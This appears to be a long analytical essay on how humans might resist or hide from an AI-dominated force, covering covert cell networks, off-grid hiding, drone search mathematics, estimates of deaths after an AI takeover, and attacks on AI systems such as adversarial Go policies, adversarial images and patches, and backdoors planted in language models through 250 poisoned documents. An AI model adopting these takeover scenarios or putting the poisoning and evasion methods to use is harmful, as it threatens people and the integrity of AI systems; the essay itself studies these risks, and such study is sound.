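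A group in which everyone knows everyone scores zero in this example, because one arrest exposes them all. *De relevantie van sociale en complexe netwerktheorie in counter-terrorism en counter-insurgency* (Lindelauf, 2009) describes how this happened to the CIA in East Berlin in the 1950s. The agency organised a group of lawyers into separate cells of three but overlooked that they all knew each other already. The Soviets arrested one of them and uncovered the whole network.

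A group whose members all talk to each other can still be the best choice against a weak investigator. In the model, seven people connected this way score higher than a star, where all messages pass through one central member, if a captured member exposes each contact less than half the time. An AI-dominated force could trace more of a captured member's contacts and spot the busiest member more easily. The model therefore suggests that better surveillance would force insurgents into structures where messages take longer.

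A star network can also work if the enemy can't reach its centre. During the Cold War, the Netherlands prepared a secret organisation to resist a Soviet occupation, and some of its agents worked alone and reported only to a base abroad. The Soviets never invaded, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. Such a base needs a country outside the enemy's control, which insurgents might find when fighting a human ruler but not when fighting an AI that governed everywhere.

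Rings also survive the loss of a member. *The topology of covert conflict* points out that a ring broken in one place still connects all the remaining members, whereas a star without its centre connects nobody. *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020), which models a leader choosing where to hide, similarly finds that a network can stay connected after a failed search only if it contains a loop.

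Leaders can also hide behind their subordinates. *How Members of Covert Networks Conceal the Identities of Their Leaders* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2021) presents a network designed so that an inner circle of "captains" passes on the leaders' influence, and proves that three standard measures of importance would rank every captain above every leader. This protects leaders whose identity is unknown, but not a famous one such as Khamenei, whose bodyguards' routines helped Israel follow him.

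### What happens to units, training and recruitment

Real groups often don't do what is best according to the model. In the 2019 review, the cells behind attacks in Madrid and five places in South East Asia became more densely connected as the attacks approached, and they seem to have done little to make their communication more secure. Planning an attack requires a lot of communication, and people who feel safe see no reason to slow it down. *Network Detection Theory and Performance* (2013) argues that covert groups may be easiest to detect during short bursts of contact like these. Before the September 2001 attacks, meetings linked distant parts of the network, and those links then went unused. A human investigator could easily miss such a meeting, but a machine that stores everyone's movements could search for it later.

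Groups under pressure also have to shrink. In another model from the review, all the members of a group know each other, and the enemy has a chance *p* of detecting any one link. The enemy will probably detect the group once it has about 1/(2p²) members, which is 50 people if *p* is 10 per cent and about 12 if it is 20 per cent. Doubling the chance of detecting a link therefore cuts the largest safe group to a quarter of its size. A group of 12 is too small to hold a town, though it can still plant a bomb or hide a fugitive.

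Training suffers because people usually have to gather for it. Al-Qaeda trained recruits in camps in Afghanistan before 2001, but by 2010 bin Laden thought even Waziristan was too dangerous for his existing members. Small cells can practise some skills alone, but not fighting alongside units they aren't allowed to know about, and a commander who takes two months to reply can't correct their mistakes.

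Recruitment may be the hardest problem, since a movement has to let strangers find it. Researchers identified about 196 pro-ISIS groups on the Russian social network VKontakte during eight months of 2015. The groups attracted more than 100,000 followers, but the researchers could record when each one appeared, merged or shut down. A secret movement avoids this exposure by recruiting friends and relatives, which is slower and produces a tightly connected group that one arrest can destroy.

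Splitting a movement into independent parts protects it from a single disaster but weakens its leaders. Al-Qaeda loosened its structure after 2001 and encouraged its affiliates to act independently. The review traces the origins of ISIS to this arrangement, and ISIS soon became one of al-Qaeda's strongest rivals. Such an insurgency might be almost impossible to wipe out, but nobody in it could order a joint offensive or promise the enemy that the fighting would stop.

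### Predicting a plan without intercepting it

The case for secure communication against a rogue AI rests on a comparison to a chess game in which Black sees the whole board but White sees only the white pieces and the black pawns. White learns of moves by the other black pieces only when they capture something or give check, and may attempt an illegal move by accident. The argument is that an AI that has hacked people's devices is in Black's position, but if human leaders can talk in private, it has to guess too.

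However, a secure room hides only a group's plans, whereas the chess variant hides the pieces themselves. In ordinary chess, players see every piece but not each other's plans, and a good chess program still beats the best humans by working out which moves are strong and preparing for them. An AI that could see an insurgency's people, vehicles and supplies could do much the same, even if it couldn't listen to the leaders' meetings.

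Hiding information from an opponent doesn't guarantee safety. In 2019 an AI called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, in which players can't see each other's cards. In the White House's account of the search for bin Laden, analysts likewise identified the probable resident of a house from its walls, its rubbish and the size of a family living there. None of the evidence officials described was a message from bin Laden himself.

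Random choices limit what prediction can achieve, at least in simple cases. Suppose that insurgents can take either of two roads and the army can watch only one. If they choose at random, the army catches them half the time, however well it understands them. If they take the easier road 80 per cent of the time, an army that knows this can watch that road and catch them 80 per cent of the time. People are bad at acting randomly, and they usually have good reasons to prefer one road, so a machine with years of data about them would probably catch them more than half the time.

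An army with enough drones would watch every likely route and wouldn't need to predict which one a group would take. Secrecy is therefore most valuable when the stronger side is short of machines and has to choose where to send them. It can also delay detection long enough for a plan that needs to stay hidden for only a few hours.

Prediction can also fail as it did in Israel in 2023, when Israeli officers had Hamas's plan but misjudged whether Hamas would use it. An AI that learned about its enemies from their past behaviour might make the same mistake about people who had never tried anything similar. However, it would be less likely to dismiss a warning out of pride or deference to rank, and insurgents could not find out what it expected of them until they acted.

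## Whether AI systems could miss people who live off the grid

Some people plan to survive an AI takeover by living without networks. *A Brief But Very Serious Word of Warning on AI*, by the founder of SurvivalBlog, a website for people who prepare for disasters, calls a fully wired city flat the worst place to be and an off-grid farm with its own spring the best. Such a farm would help against an AI that traced people only through phones and payments, but property records and aerial images could still reveal it.

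An AI system could miss a household that lives off the grid because it has no data about the people there. It could also have data, such as a picture of their roof, and misread or ignore it. Or it could be able to find them but have no reason to look. New sensors would fill in missing data, and retraining would fix many of the errors, but neither would lead a system to search if it had no reason to.

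### People without records

The political scientist James Scott used the word "legibility" for how well an outsider can understand a population from records and standard categories. One of his examples in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) is a Connecticut road that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Both names work locally, but several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. An ambulance dispatcher needs a name that fits only one road, so the state calls it Route 77.

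Early states had few such labels for people. When Florence tried to record its inhabitants in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, but only a tenth did in the countryside. The census failed, largely because people were slow to cooperate. Many people in the poorest and remotest parts of Tuscany had no family name until the seventeenth century. An official looking for a particular person in such a society needed what Scott calls a "local tracker", a resident willing to share what everyone there already knew, though the tracker could also mislead him. Armies fighting insurgents have depended on informers because they too could not identify people without local help.

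AI might remove part of this protection. Clerks needed Route 77 because they could not learn every village's names for its roads. A language model with enough local messages could probably work out which Durham Road a caller means from where the caller lives. Customs that used to confuse outsiders would then hide people less well. People who appear in no written records would remain hard to find, and there are still many of them. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, roughly half of them children.

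A government that lacks records can also create them. *Letters Department* (Levy, 2010) points out that Scott's planners respond to missing information by reshaping society to make it more knowable, and that they often learn much of what they need. An AI-dominated force could make everyone register, or move scattered families into settlements where it could watch them. Scott counts forced resettlement among the ways states have made societies more knowable. People who try to stay hard to measure may suffer for it. France taxed houses by their doors and windows until 1917, so peasants built homes with as few openings as possible, and according to Scott's Cato Unbound essay this harmed the health of the rural population for more than a century.

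Once nearly everyone has a record, a gap in it can attract attention. Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, used a phone app to communicate with a surveillance system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes what researchers found when they reverse-engineered the app. The system tracked people's phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitored their electricity use. It had a screen for people who had "gone off-grid". Officials also treated people as suspicious if they avoided the front door, didn't socialise with neighbours, used a phone registered to someone else, or left their home area without permission. According to SecurityWeek, not using a smartphone was also considered suspicious.

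This took a lot of work but not advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seemed to run on simple rules, such as investigating any driver whose name didn't match the car's registration. The authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit people at home, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from trying to keep up with the system's demands. The researchers could examine the app but couldn't examine the central computers, so they learned what the police looked for but not how many hidden people the police found.

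People without phone or internet records stand out less where many others have none. Suppose ten fugitives without phones live in a district of 100,000 people. Investigators would have to check 1,000 people if 1 per cent of residents have no phone, and 40,000 if 40 per cent have none. Living without the internet is unusual in Seoul but common in much of rural Africa, and the International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people worldwide were still offline in 2025.

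It also matters whether a person was ever in the records. A family that has never had a phone leaves no gap in phone records, but someone who gives one up leaves a date and a last known location from which a search can start.

### Data that a machine misreads

People without records still need shelter, and satellites can photograph it. In 2021 Google researchers trained a model on 1.75 million buildings that people had outlined by hand, then used it to map buildings across most of Africa. Each pixel covered about 50 centimetres of ground, so a hut three metres across would be only about six pixels wide. The model had trouble with small buildings, with walls and roofs of natural materials that blended into the landscape, and with rocks that looked like houses. A hut under closed forest doesn't appear in the images at all. The model was therefore weakest on the kinds of shelter that people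 in hiding would be most likely to build.

Population maps have a similar weakness. In 2025, Josias Láng-Ritter and colleagues reported that five widely used maps had missed between 53 and 84 per cent of the people counted as displaced by dam projects in 35 countries. Other researchers doubt that places flooded by dams are typical of the countryside. But even with a much smaller error, an AI relying on these maps would start with a poor idea of where people live.

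Training data also causes errors at closer range. AI models learn to recognise objects from examples, most of which come from richer, better connected places. In 2019, Terrance DeVries and colleagues found that commercial image-recognition systems did worse on household goods from poor homes. Several labelled a bar of soap from Nepal as food. Presumably even fewer training examples show people who live without bought goods.

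Relying on such mistakes would be risky. A heat sensor detects a warm body whatever the person wears or owns. A machine can also mistake an unfamiliar object for a weapon, such as a herder's staff for a rifle, and a false alarm from an armed drone is worse than a miss. The mistakes may not last, either. An AI that captured one hidden camp could use pictures of it to train its systems to recognise others, then search its old images again and find people it had missed, even if they had done nothing new.

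Software can also detect people and then discard the result. A system that searches for trucks and rocket launchers may filter out a few people gathering berries because its designers didn't want such detections reported. If someone changed the filter, the system could start reporting them.

### Long periods in hiding

A few people have stayed hidden for years from modern states, though none of them faced an AI-dominated force.

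| Who | Where | Years hidden | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Lykov family | Siberian forest | 42 (1936–1978) | A helicopter pilot saw their garden |
| Hiroo Onoda | Lubang, a Philippine island | 29 (1945–1974) | A traveller met him, and his former commander ordered him to stop fighting |
| Christopher Knight | Woods in Maine | 27 (1986–2013) | A motion sensor caught him stealing food |
| Eric Rudolph | Mountains of North Carolina | 5 (1998–2003) | A policeman found him behind a grocery shop |

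The Lykovs fled religious persecution in 1936 and had almost no human contact until 1978, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Russian Family Lived Alone in the Siberian Wilderness for 40 Years*. All That's Interesting's *Meet The Lykov Family That Survived Alone In The Siberian Wilderness* (2018) reports that they lived more than 150 miles from the nearest known settlement, and that the Soviet authorities had no record of anyone in the district. But they needed a garden to survive, and its furrows ran across a clearing thousands of feet up a mountain. Dash (2013), in *Lost in the Taiga*, observes that armies of explorers can disappear in the forest, but that it is much easier to see into from the air. A pilot spotted the garden while looking for somewhere to land a party of geologists.

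Officials had no records of the Lykovs, but the family could be spotted from the air and stayed hidden only because nobody flew over. Software that searches satellite images would probably have found them much sooner. Brazil has used satellite images since 2004 to detect new clearings in the Amazon, mainly to catch illegal loggers, and a system like that can find a clearing without any record of people living nearby.

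Onoda is the only one of these people who went on fighting. He was a Japanese intelligence officer who didn't believe the Second World War had ended. One of his three companions surrendered and the other two died in clashes, the second in 1972. The islanders on Lubang knew about the group all along, because it stole their rice and cattle and killed about 30 of them. Search parties looked for Onoda repeatedly and dropped leaflets telling him the war was over. In the end he approached a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, who had come to look for him.

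Knight lived a few minutes' walk from holiday cabins and broke into them and a nearby camp about a thousand times for food and supplies. He avoided lighting fires in case someone saw the smoke. His neighbours knew there was a thief but did not know who he was, and his family had never reported him missing. A game warden finally caught him by installing a cheap alarm in the camp's kitchen.

Rudolph, who had bombed the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta, faced the largest search. Hundreds of agents hunted him with dogs and helicopters with heat sensors, and the FBI offered a million dollars for help catching him. They failed to find him in the forest, and a young local policeman on night patrol came across him looking for food in a town.

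Most of these people were found because they needed food. Knight and Rudolph had to take it from other people, and the Lykovs had to clear land to grow it. Someone hiding in a forest can carry enough food for a week, but not for a decade. An AI without enough drones to search the whole forest could therefore watch fields, shops and food warehouses instead.

Peoples without outside contact have lived apart for far longer, but often not in secret. Brazilian officials look for the gardens and roofs of isolated groups from planes and in satellite images, so that they can keep loggers and miners away. They monitored one man, the last of his people, from 1996 until his death in 2022, though he refused all contact. India knows that people live on North Sentinel Island and forbids anyone to approach it. These groups remain apart mainly because governments choose to leave them alone.

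These cases don't show how likely hiding is to succeed. People who hid successfully until they died are missing from the sample because nobody ever learned of them, and their absence makes hiding look harder than it is. Most people who gave up or got caught within a month are also missing, because writers rarely cover them, and that makes hiding look easier than it is. There is no good way to estimate the size of either effect.

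### How long a search would take

The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out a simple formula for search while helping the US Navy to hunt submarines in the Second World War. It gives the chance *P* of having found a target after searching at random for a time *t*:

P = 1 − exp(−W·v·t/A)

Here *A* is the area to search, *v* is the combined speed of all the searchers, and *W* is the sweep width. For a perfect sensor, *W* is the width of the strip in which it detects every target, and it is narrower for an imperfect sensor to account for the targets it flies over and misses.

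The formula comes from dividing the flight into short stretches. A searcher who travels a distance *d* covers an area of W·d, so the chance of missing the target on that stretch is 1 − W·d/A. To miss it on the whole flight, the searcher has to miss it on every stretch, so the chances multiply. As the stretches get shorter, the product approaches exp(−W·L/A), where *L* is the total distance flown, or v·t.

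A fleet of 1,000 drones searching 100,000 km², about the area of South Korea, would sweep 10,000 km² an hour if each drone flew at 100 km/h and the sweep width *W* were 0.1 km. Tree cover might cut *W* a hundredfold, to one metre. A drone would then usually fly straight over people without detecting them, and only occasionally glimpse one through a gap.

| | Time for a 63% chance of detection | Time for a 99% chance |
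|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 10 hours | 46 hours |
| Tree cover | 42 days | 192 days |

After ten hours over open ground, the drones have swept an area as large as the whole territory, but random flight covers some places twice and others not at all. Drones flying in rows could cover all of it in the same time. The formula therefore overestimates the chance that a person who stays still in the open will escape a well-organised search.

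In other ways, the model overstates how easily drones find people. Most importantly, it assumes that the target stays detectable, so every pass has the same chance of success and trees can only delay detection. A person who is outdoors a fifth of the time, at moments unrelated to the search, takes five times as long to find. On open ground, that increases the search time from 46 hours to almost ten days. But if the person goes into a cave whenever a drone approaches, the drones may never find them. If a fifth of the people in hiding live permanently underground, the drones can find at most 80 per cent of the group.

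The example also assumes that the drones never land, crash or recharge, so a real force would need many more than 1,000 drones to keep 1,000 in the air. It ignores false alarms too. If the drones mistook an animal for a person once in every 10 km² swept, they would raise 10,000 false alarms in the first ten hours over open ground, and something would have to go and check each one.

Searchers would save the most time by knowing where to start. If a phone's last signal or a stolen sack of rice narrowed the search to 1,000 km², a hundredth of the original area, that would exactly cancel the effect of the trees, and search times would return to 10 and 46 hours. People who left no records would therefore benefit even if they could not stay out of sight, because the AI would have to search the whole area.

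### An AI with no interest in looking

Keeping 1,000 drones over a forest for half a year is expensive, and an AI might see no benefit in it. Some forecasters use this point to argue that an AI is unlikely to kill everyone. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") and 89 experts estimated risks to humanity. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. According to Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, the typical superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the typical AI expert gave it 3 per cent. Both groups thought AI was several times more likely to kill over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

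Many of them thought the last survivors would be extremely hard to kill. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples, who don't depend on anyone else's infrastructure. Another argued that an AI afraid of being switched off would hardly see a jungle village as a threat. A third argued that an AI would have no reason to exterminate remote villagers, just as it would have no reason to exterminate raccoons.

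RAND reached a similar view in a 2025 study by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to. They started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and dispersed for any AI to wipe out, and then tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

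The team thought some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and cold even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But the team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would then be communities that cut themselves off, which the AI would have to infect or kill in some other way. The AI could also make the whole planet uninhabitable by producing a few hundred megatons of industrial gases that warm the climate far more than carbon dioxide does.

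Scientific American lists four things the AI would need, and Vermeer's team thought it would fail if it lacked any of them. It would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep going after human society had collapsed. On this analysis, isolated people are the reason a terrible plague might not cause extinction.

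Critics accept that killing everyone is difficult but doubt that this would keep the survivors safe, partly because an AI, unlike a virus, could adapt its methods to them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that the forecasters rated AI as the most likely cause of extinction because it could deliberately hunt survivors down. The 99.99 per cent figure describes a single pathogen, and the AI could still use drones against anyone who survived it.

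Survivors might also die without anyone hunting them. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that a superintelligence in control of the world could expand its industry very quickly. It might cover the Earth with power stations and data centres, whose waste heat would scorch everything else, or cool the planet so that its computers ran more efficiently. Either change could kill the people of a village in New Guinea even if the AI didn't know about them. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that such an AI might burn living things for energy to speed up its other projects.

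A conqueror can rule a country without killing most of its people. German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam in May 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way could kill the remaining people over centuries if it wanted to, so the difficulty of killing everyone at once would mostly delay human extinction.

It is much less clear whether an AI would want to. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that sparing humanity would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even very slightly might therefore spare them. The notes put the chance of extinction after an AI takeover at about 25 per cent and the expected death toll at about half of humanity, but describe these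 numbers as one researcher's guesses. A commenter who followed the same reasoning thought it much less likely that an AI would care even slightly.

According to the notes, an AI with a very slight concern for people might still boil the oceans while keeping humans alive in a shelter. It would have to find people before it could shelter them, so being hard to find could be fatal, even though it helps against an AI that wants people dead.

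Some of the disagreement comes from asking about different periods. RAND asked whether an AI could finish off a scattered species with tools that people already understand, while AISafety.info asks what would happen to survivors after a superintelligence had won completely. Both could be right, because remote communities might survive the war and then be killed by the industry that followed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried to settle a related dispute by having 22 sceptics and worried experts argue for eight weeks. The sceptics ended with a 0.12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the worried experts with 20 per cent, both close to where they had started. They still disagreed about, among other things, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI.

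An AI's indifference could protect people who live off the grid during the war itself, the period that matters most for an insurgency. An AI with rivals to fight and factories to build has better uses for its drones than searching a forest for foragers. It might even leave them alone as part of an unspoken bargain. But a hidden group with computers and engineers would attract more interest than a group of herders, because it might be able to build another AI. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing people with that ability would be easier than monitoring them for ever.

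### Fighting without being noticed

If an AI ignores people because they are harmless, they lose that protection when they attack it, and the AI also learns where to start searching. Suppose a few fighters blow up a power line at the edge of the forest in the search example, then walk away at 4 km/h for five hours before they hide. They could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of the attack, an area of about 1,260 km². The same 1,000 drones would need about 58 hours to have a 99 per cent chance of finding them under the trees, compared with 192 days if the drones had to search the whole territory.

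Spreading out helps individuals more than it helps a movement. If 20 camps are hidden under the trees, the drones have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one within ten days. The other 19 may be safe for months if nobody in the first camp knows where they are. But camps this isolated can't plan an attack together. Five thousand survivors, enough that the forecasters wouldn't count humanity as extinct, would make 250 bands of 20 people, most of which might never learn that the others existed.

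Long isolation also wears down the ability to fight. The Lykovs' metal pots rusted through, and the birch-bark replacements couldn't be put on a fire. They had no guns or bows. A late snowfall destroyed their crops in 1961, and the mother starved so that her children could eat. Rudolph, a trained soldier with a supply of explosives, carried out no known bombings in his five years in hiding. Onoda's group killed about one person a year and never threatened anyone's control of Lubang.

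Onoda kept search parties occupied for decades, and a human government might eventually have grown tired of paying for them. An AI-dominated force would be under much less of that pressure. A few hidden people could still do it serious harm if they waited for the right moment and struck something it couldn't quickly replace, such as a large transformer or the drones' control station. They would probably get only one chance before the drones came, so the damage would have to be worth more to them than staying hidden.

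## Small specialised systems that exploit the weaknesses of machines

A small group might be able to make some of an AI-dominated force's machines fail, even though it can't overpower the force. A counter-AI system is a tool built to deceive, disable or remove another AI system. It is often an AI that does only one job, so it can be much smaller and cheaper than its target. In experiments, such systems have beaten far more capable ones, though mostly under conditions that insurgents would struggle to meet.

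### Beating a superhuman Go program

The clearest experiment used the board game Go, in which two players place stones and try to surround territory and each other's pieces. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest Go program available to the public and plays far better than any human.

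KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The attacking program trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from the games. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and see its response, but not its internal values. It used these responses to predict KataGo's replies when planning ahead. The attacker began by playing at random, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it was winning often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo look further ahead as well.

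The first attacker used 0.13 per cent of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

Training against the patched version produced a program with a different attack. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. Training this attacker took 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo, or about six years of work for a single V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. It won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.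 For most of a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The attacker otherwise played poorly and lost to amateurs. It won because it had found one specific mistake, which was simple enough for people to exploit too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* describes how he slowly encircled the program's stones while playing in the corners to distract it. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent.

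### Defences against new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By the following May, the retrained program beat the original attacker in all 50 games of one test. After further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of its games against the same program, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

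Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- KataGo's developers kept adding examples of known attacks to its training. A new attacker used a different trick, luring KataGo into needlessly giving away two stones, and won 91 per cent of its games with 6 per cent of KataGo's computing.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the program then trained against it. A fresh attacker won 81 per cent of its games with less than 5 per cent of the program's computing.
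- They built a Go program on another type of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. An attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games.

The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks. The attacker that won 81 per cent of its games after the nine rounds won only 4 per cent when the program examined eight times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them.

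Both Go studies suggested that programs might become more robust if they trained against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this idea in the fighting game Street Fighter. Programs trained this way were mostly harder to exploit, but a newly trained attacker still learned to beat each of them more than half the time.

Attackers also have an advantage against language models, at least small ones. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied models with up to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing, attacks succeeded more often. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defence might eventually need less computing than attack.

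This kind of advantage helps an attacker whose budget is at least comparable to the defender's. Suppose that when the defender spends a hundred times as much, the attacker has to spend only ten times as much to keep up. Even so, a group with three computers can't get thirty, while a government or an AI with thousands of data centres may well manage a hundredfold increase.

### Unlimited practice

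The attackers in these experiments could practise against their target as often as their computing power allowed. An insurgent who tests a disguise on an armed drone may be killed if it fails. The target's software also stayed the same while each attacker trained, whereas a real army could study its failures and change the software.

The Go attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained against. Wang and colleagues tested it on two other superhuman programs, and it won 6.1 per cent of games against one and 3.5 per cent against the other.

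People applied the attack to new targets better than the program did. Pelrine understood the weakness and could adapt to a different opponent, and other players have since beaten several top Go programs in the same way. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on a public system and then use it on a private one. Insurgents might similarly study a captured drone, or a public model of similar design, for a weakness that the enemy's machines share. If thousands of those machines ran the same software, one attack could work against all of them until the next update.

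### Images that a network misreads

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that an AI system misreads it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives a quick way to calculate one for a system that classifies images:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here *x* is the image, represented as a list of numbers for the brightness of its pixels. The correct label is *y*, the network's parameters are *θ*, and *J* measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how *J* would change if each number in the image rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, and *ε* is a small step size. Adding *η* to the image therefore moves every number by the same small amount, in whichever direction makes the network more wrong.

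Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. A very simple network might multiply each number in the image by a weight and add up the results. If there are *n* numbers and every weight has size *m*, the formula pushes all the terms the same way and shifts the total by n·m·ε. Random noise pushes some terms up and others down, and typically shifts the total by only about √n·m·ε. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so the calculated change has almost 400 times the effect of random noise of the same size. A network can therefore classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misread one that looks normal to a person. In one test of the method, a network misread 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

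Calculating the gradient directly requires the network's parameters, which an enemy would try to keep secret. The method also changes every pixel that reaches the network, which a person standing in front of a camera can't do.

### Patterns, disguises and decoys

Researchers have designed patterns that people can print and wear. *PBCAT* (2025) traces their development from single patches to repeating textures that work from several angles, and then to designs that resemble ordinary camouflage. For *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patches in view of a detection system, which failed to detect the volunteers. The patches worked despite common changes in pose and camera angle.

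Other tests were less demanding than they sound. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test filmed from a car approaching a person who held a patch. A small detector missed the person for more than two seconds over the last 4 metres, so the car must have been moving at no more than about 7 km/h. A surveillance drone usually watches from much farther away. Patch designers also often know exactly which detector they want to fool. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes complete knowledge of one detector while the patch is being made, though the patch's designers expect it to work on unfamiliar detectors too.

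A person also has to stay hidden in more than one image. A camera that checks ten images a second checks 600 a minute, so a pattern that failed on 1 per cent of them would expose its wearer about six times a minute, although some systems ignore such brief detections. A pattern printed for ordinary cameras does not hide body heat, and people nearby may remember the unusual clothing. Developers can also train detectors on these patterns, as *PBCAT* proposes.

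US Marines fooled an AI detector without calculating anything. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing the detector for Squad X, a programme that DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes as an attempt to make AI a partner of infantry squads. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from a 2023 book by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst. Marines spent six days walking in front of the detector to train it to recognise people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree.

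The software had learned what walking people look like, and the Marines didn't look like that. A human guard would have noticed them easily. But the Marines had spent almost a week with the machine and knew what it had learned, which gave them some of the access that the Go attacker had. DARPA told Business Insider (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023) that the machine was an early prototype and that the team's next experiment exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment, but it gave no figures. Scharre also cautioned that the result didn't represent what AI could do by 2023. Newer systems can describe a scene in words and would probably flag a cardboard box moving towards them.

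Decoys work by causing false positives. The dummy tanks in Kosovo had to fool pilots, but a decoy meant for software needs only the features the software uses to recognise a target. In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, according to Ukrainian officials. A cruise missile costs far more than a wooden model, so the exchange strongly favoured Ukraine. An army that attacks with cheap drones loses much less when it hits a decoy, and it can add footage of the destroyed decoy to its training data. Decoys also endanger anyone who lives near them.

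### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also be able to build a weakness into an AI system before anyone uses it. An attacker who can slip material into the training data might create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make each model write gibberish whenever its prompt contained a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few to create this backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

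The attack in the experiment needed only 250 documents, which made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for that model would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length. A small group could write 250 documents and publish them on the web.

It is much less certain that insurgents could disable an army this way. The largest model in the experiment was small compared with the leading systems of 2026, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Backdoors can also produce more complex behaviour. In a further test, the researchers used poisoned examples to make an existing model answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. But further training on clean data gradually weakened another of their backdoors. An attacker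 would also have to get the documents past any filters and later present the trigger to the right machine.

Timing may be the largest obstacle. Insurgents would have to plant the documents before the enemy's model is trained, and probably before anyone knows which model will matter. An army that trains its drones on its own footage gives outsiders little chance to interfere, so insurgents would need someone inside.

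Feldman and colleagues describe an early version of such sabotage. In 1023, agents of an Indian ruler drugged the water of the war elephants belonging to Mahmud of Ghazni, whose empire covered much of modern Iran, Afghanistan and Pakistan. The elephants rampaged through his camp, but their handlers led them into the forest to recover. The saboteurs had to reach the animals' water supply, and they disabled the elephants only temporarily.

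### Drones against drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly an opponent can respond to a successful countermeasure. Jamming drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Feldman and colleagues note that Ukraine answered heavy Russian jamming with AI-enhanced drones that could operate without human supervision. Both armies also use fibre-optic drones, which have no radio link to jam.

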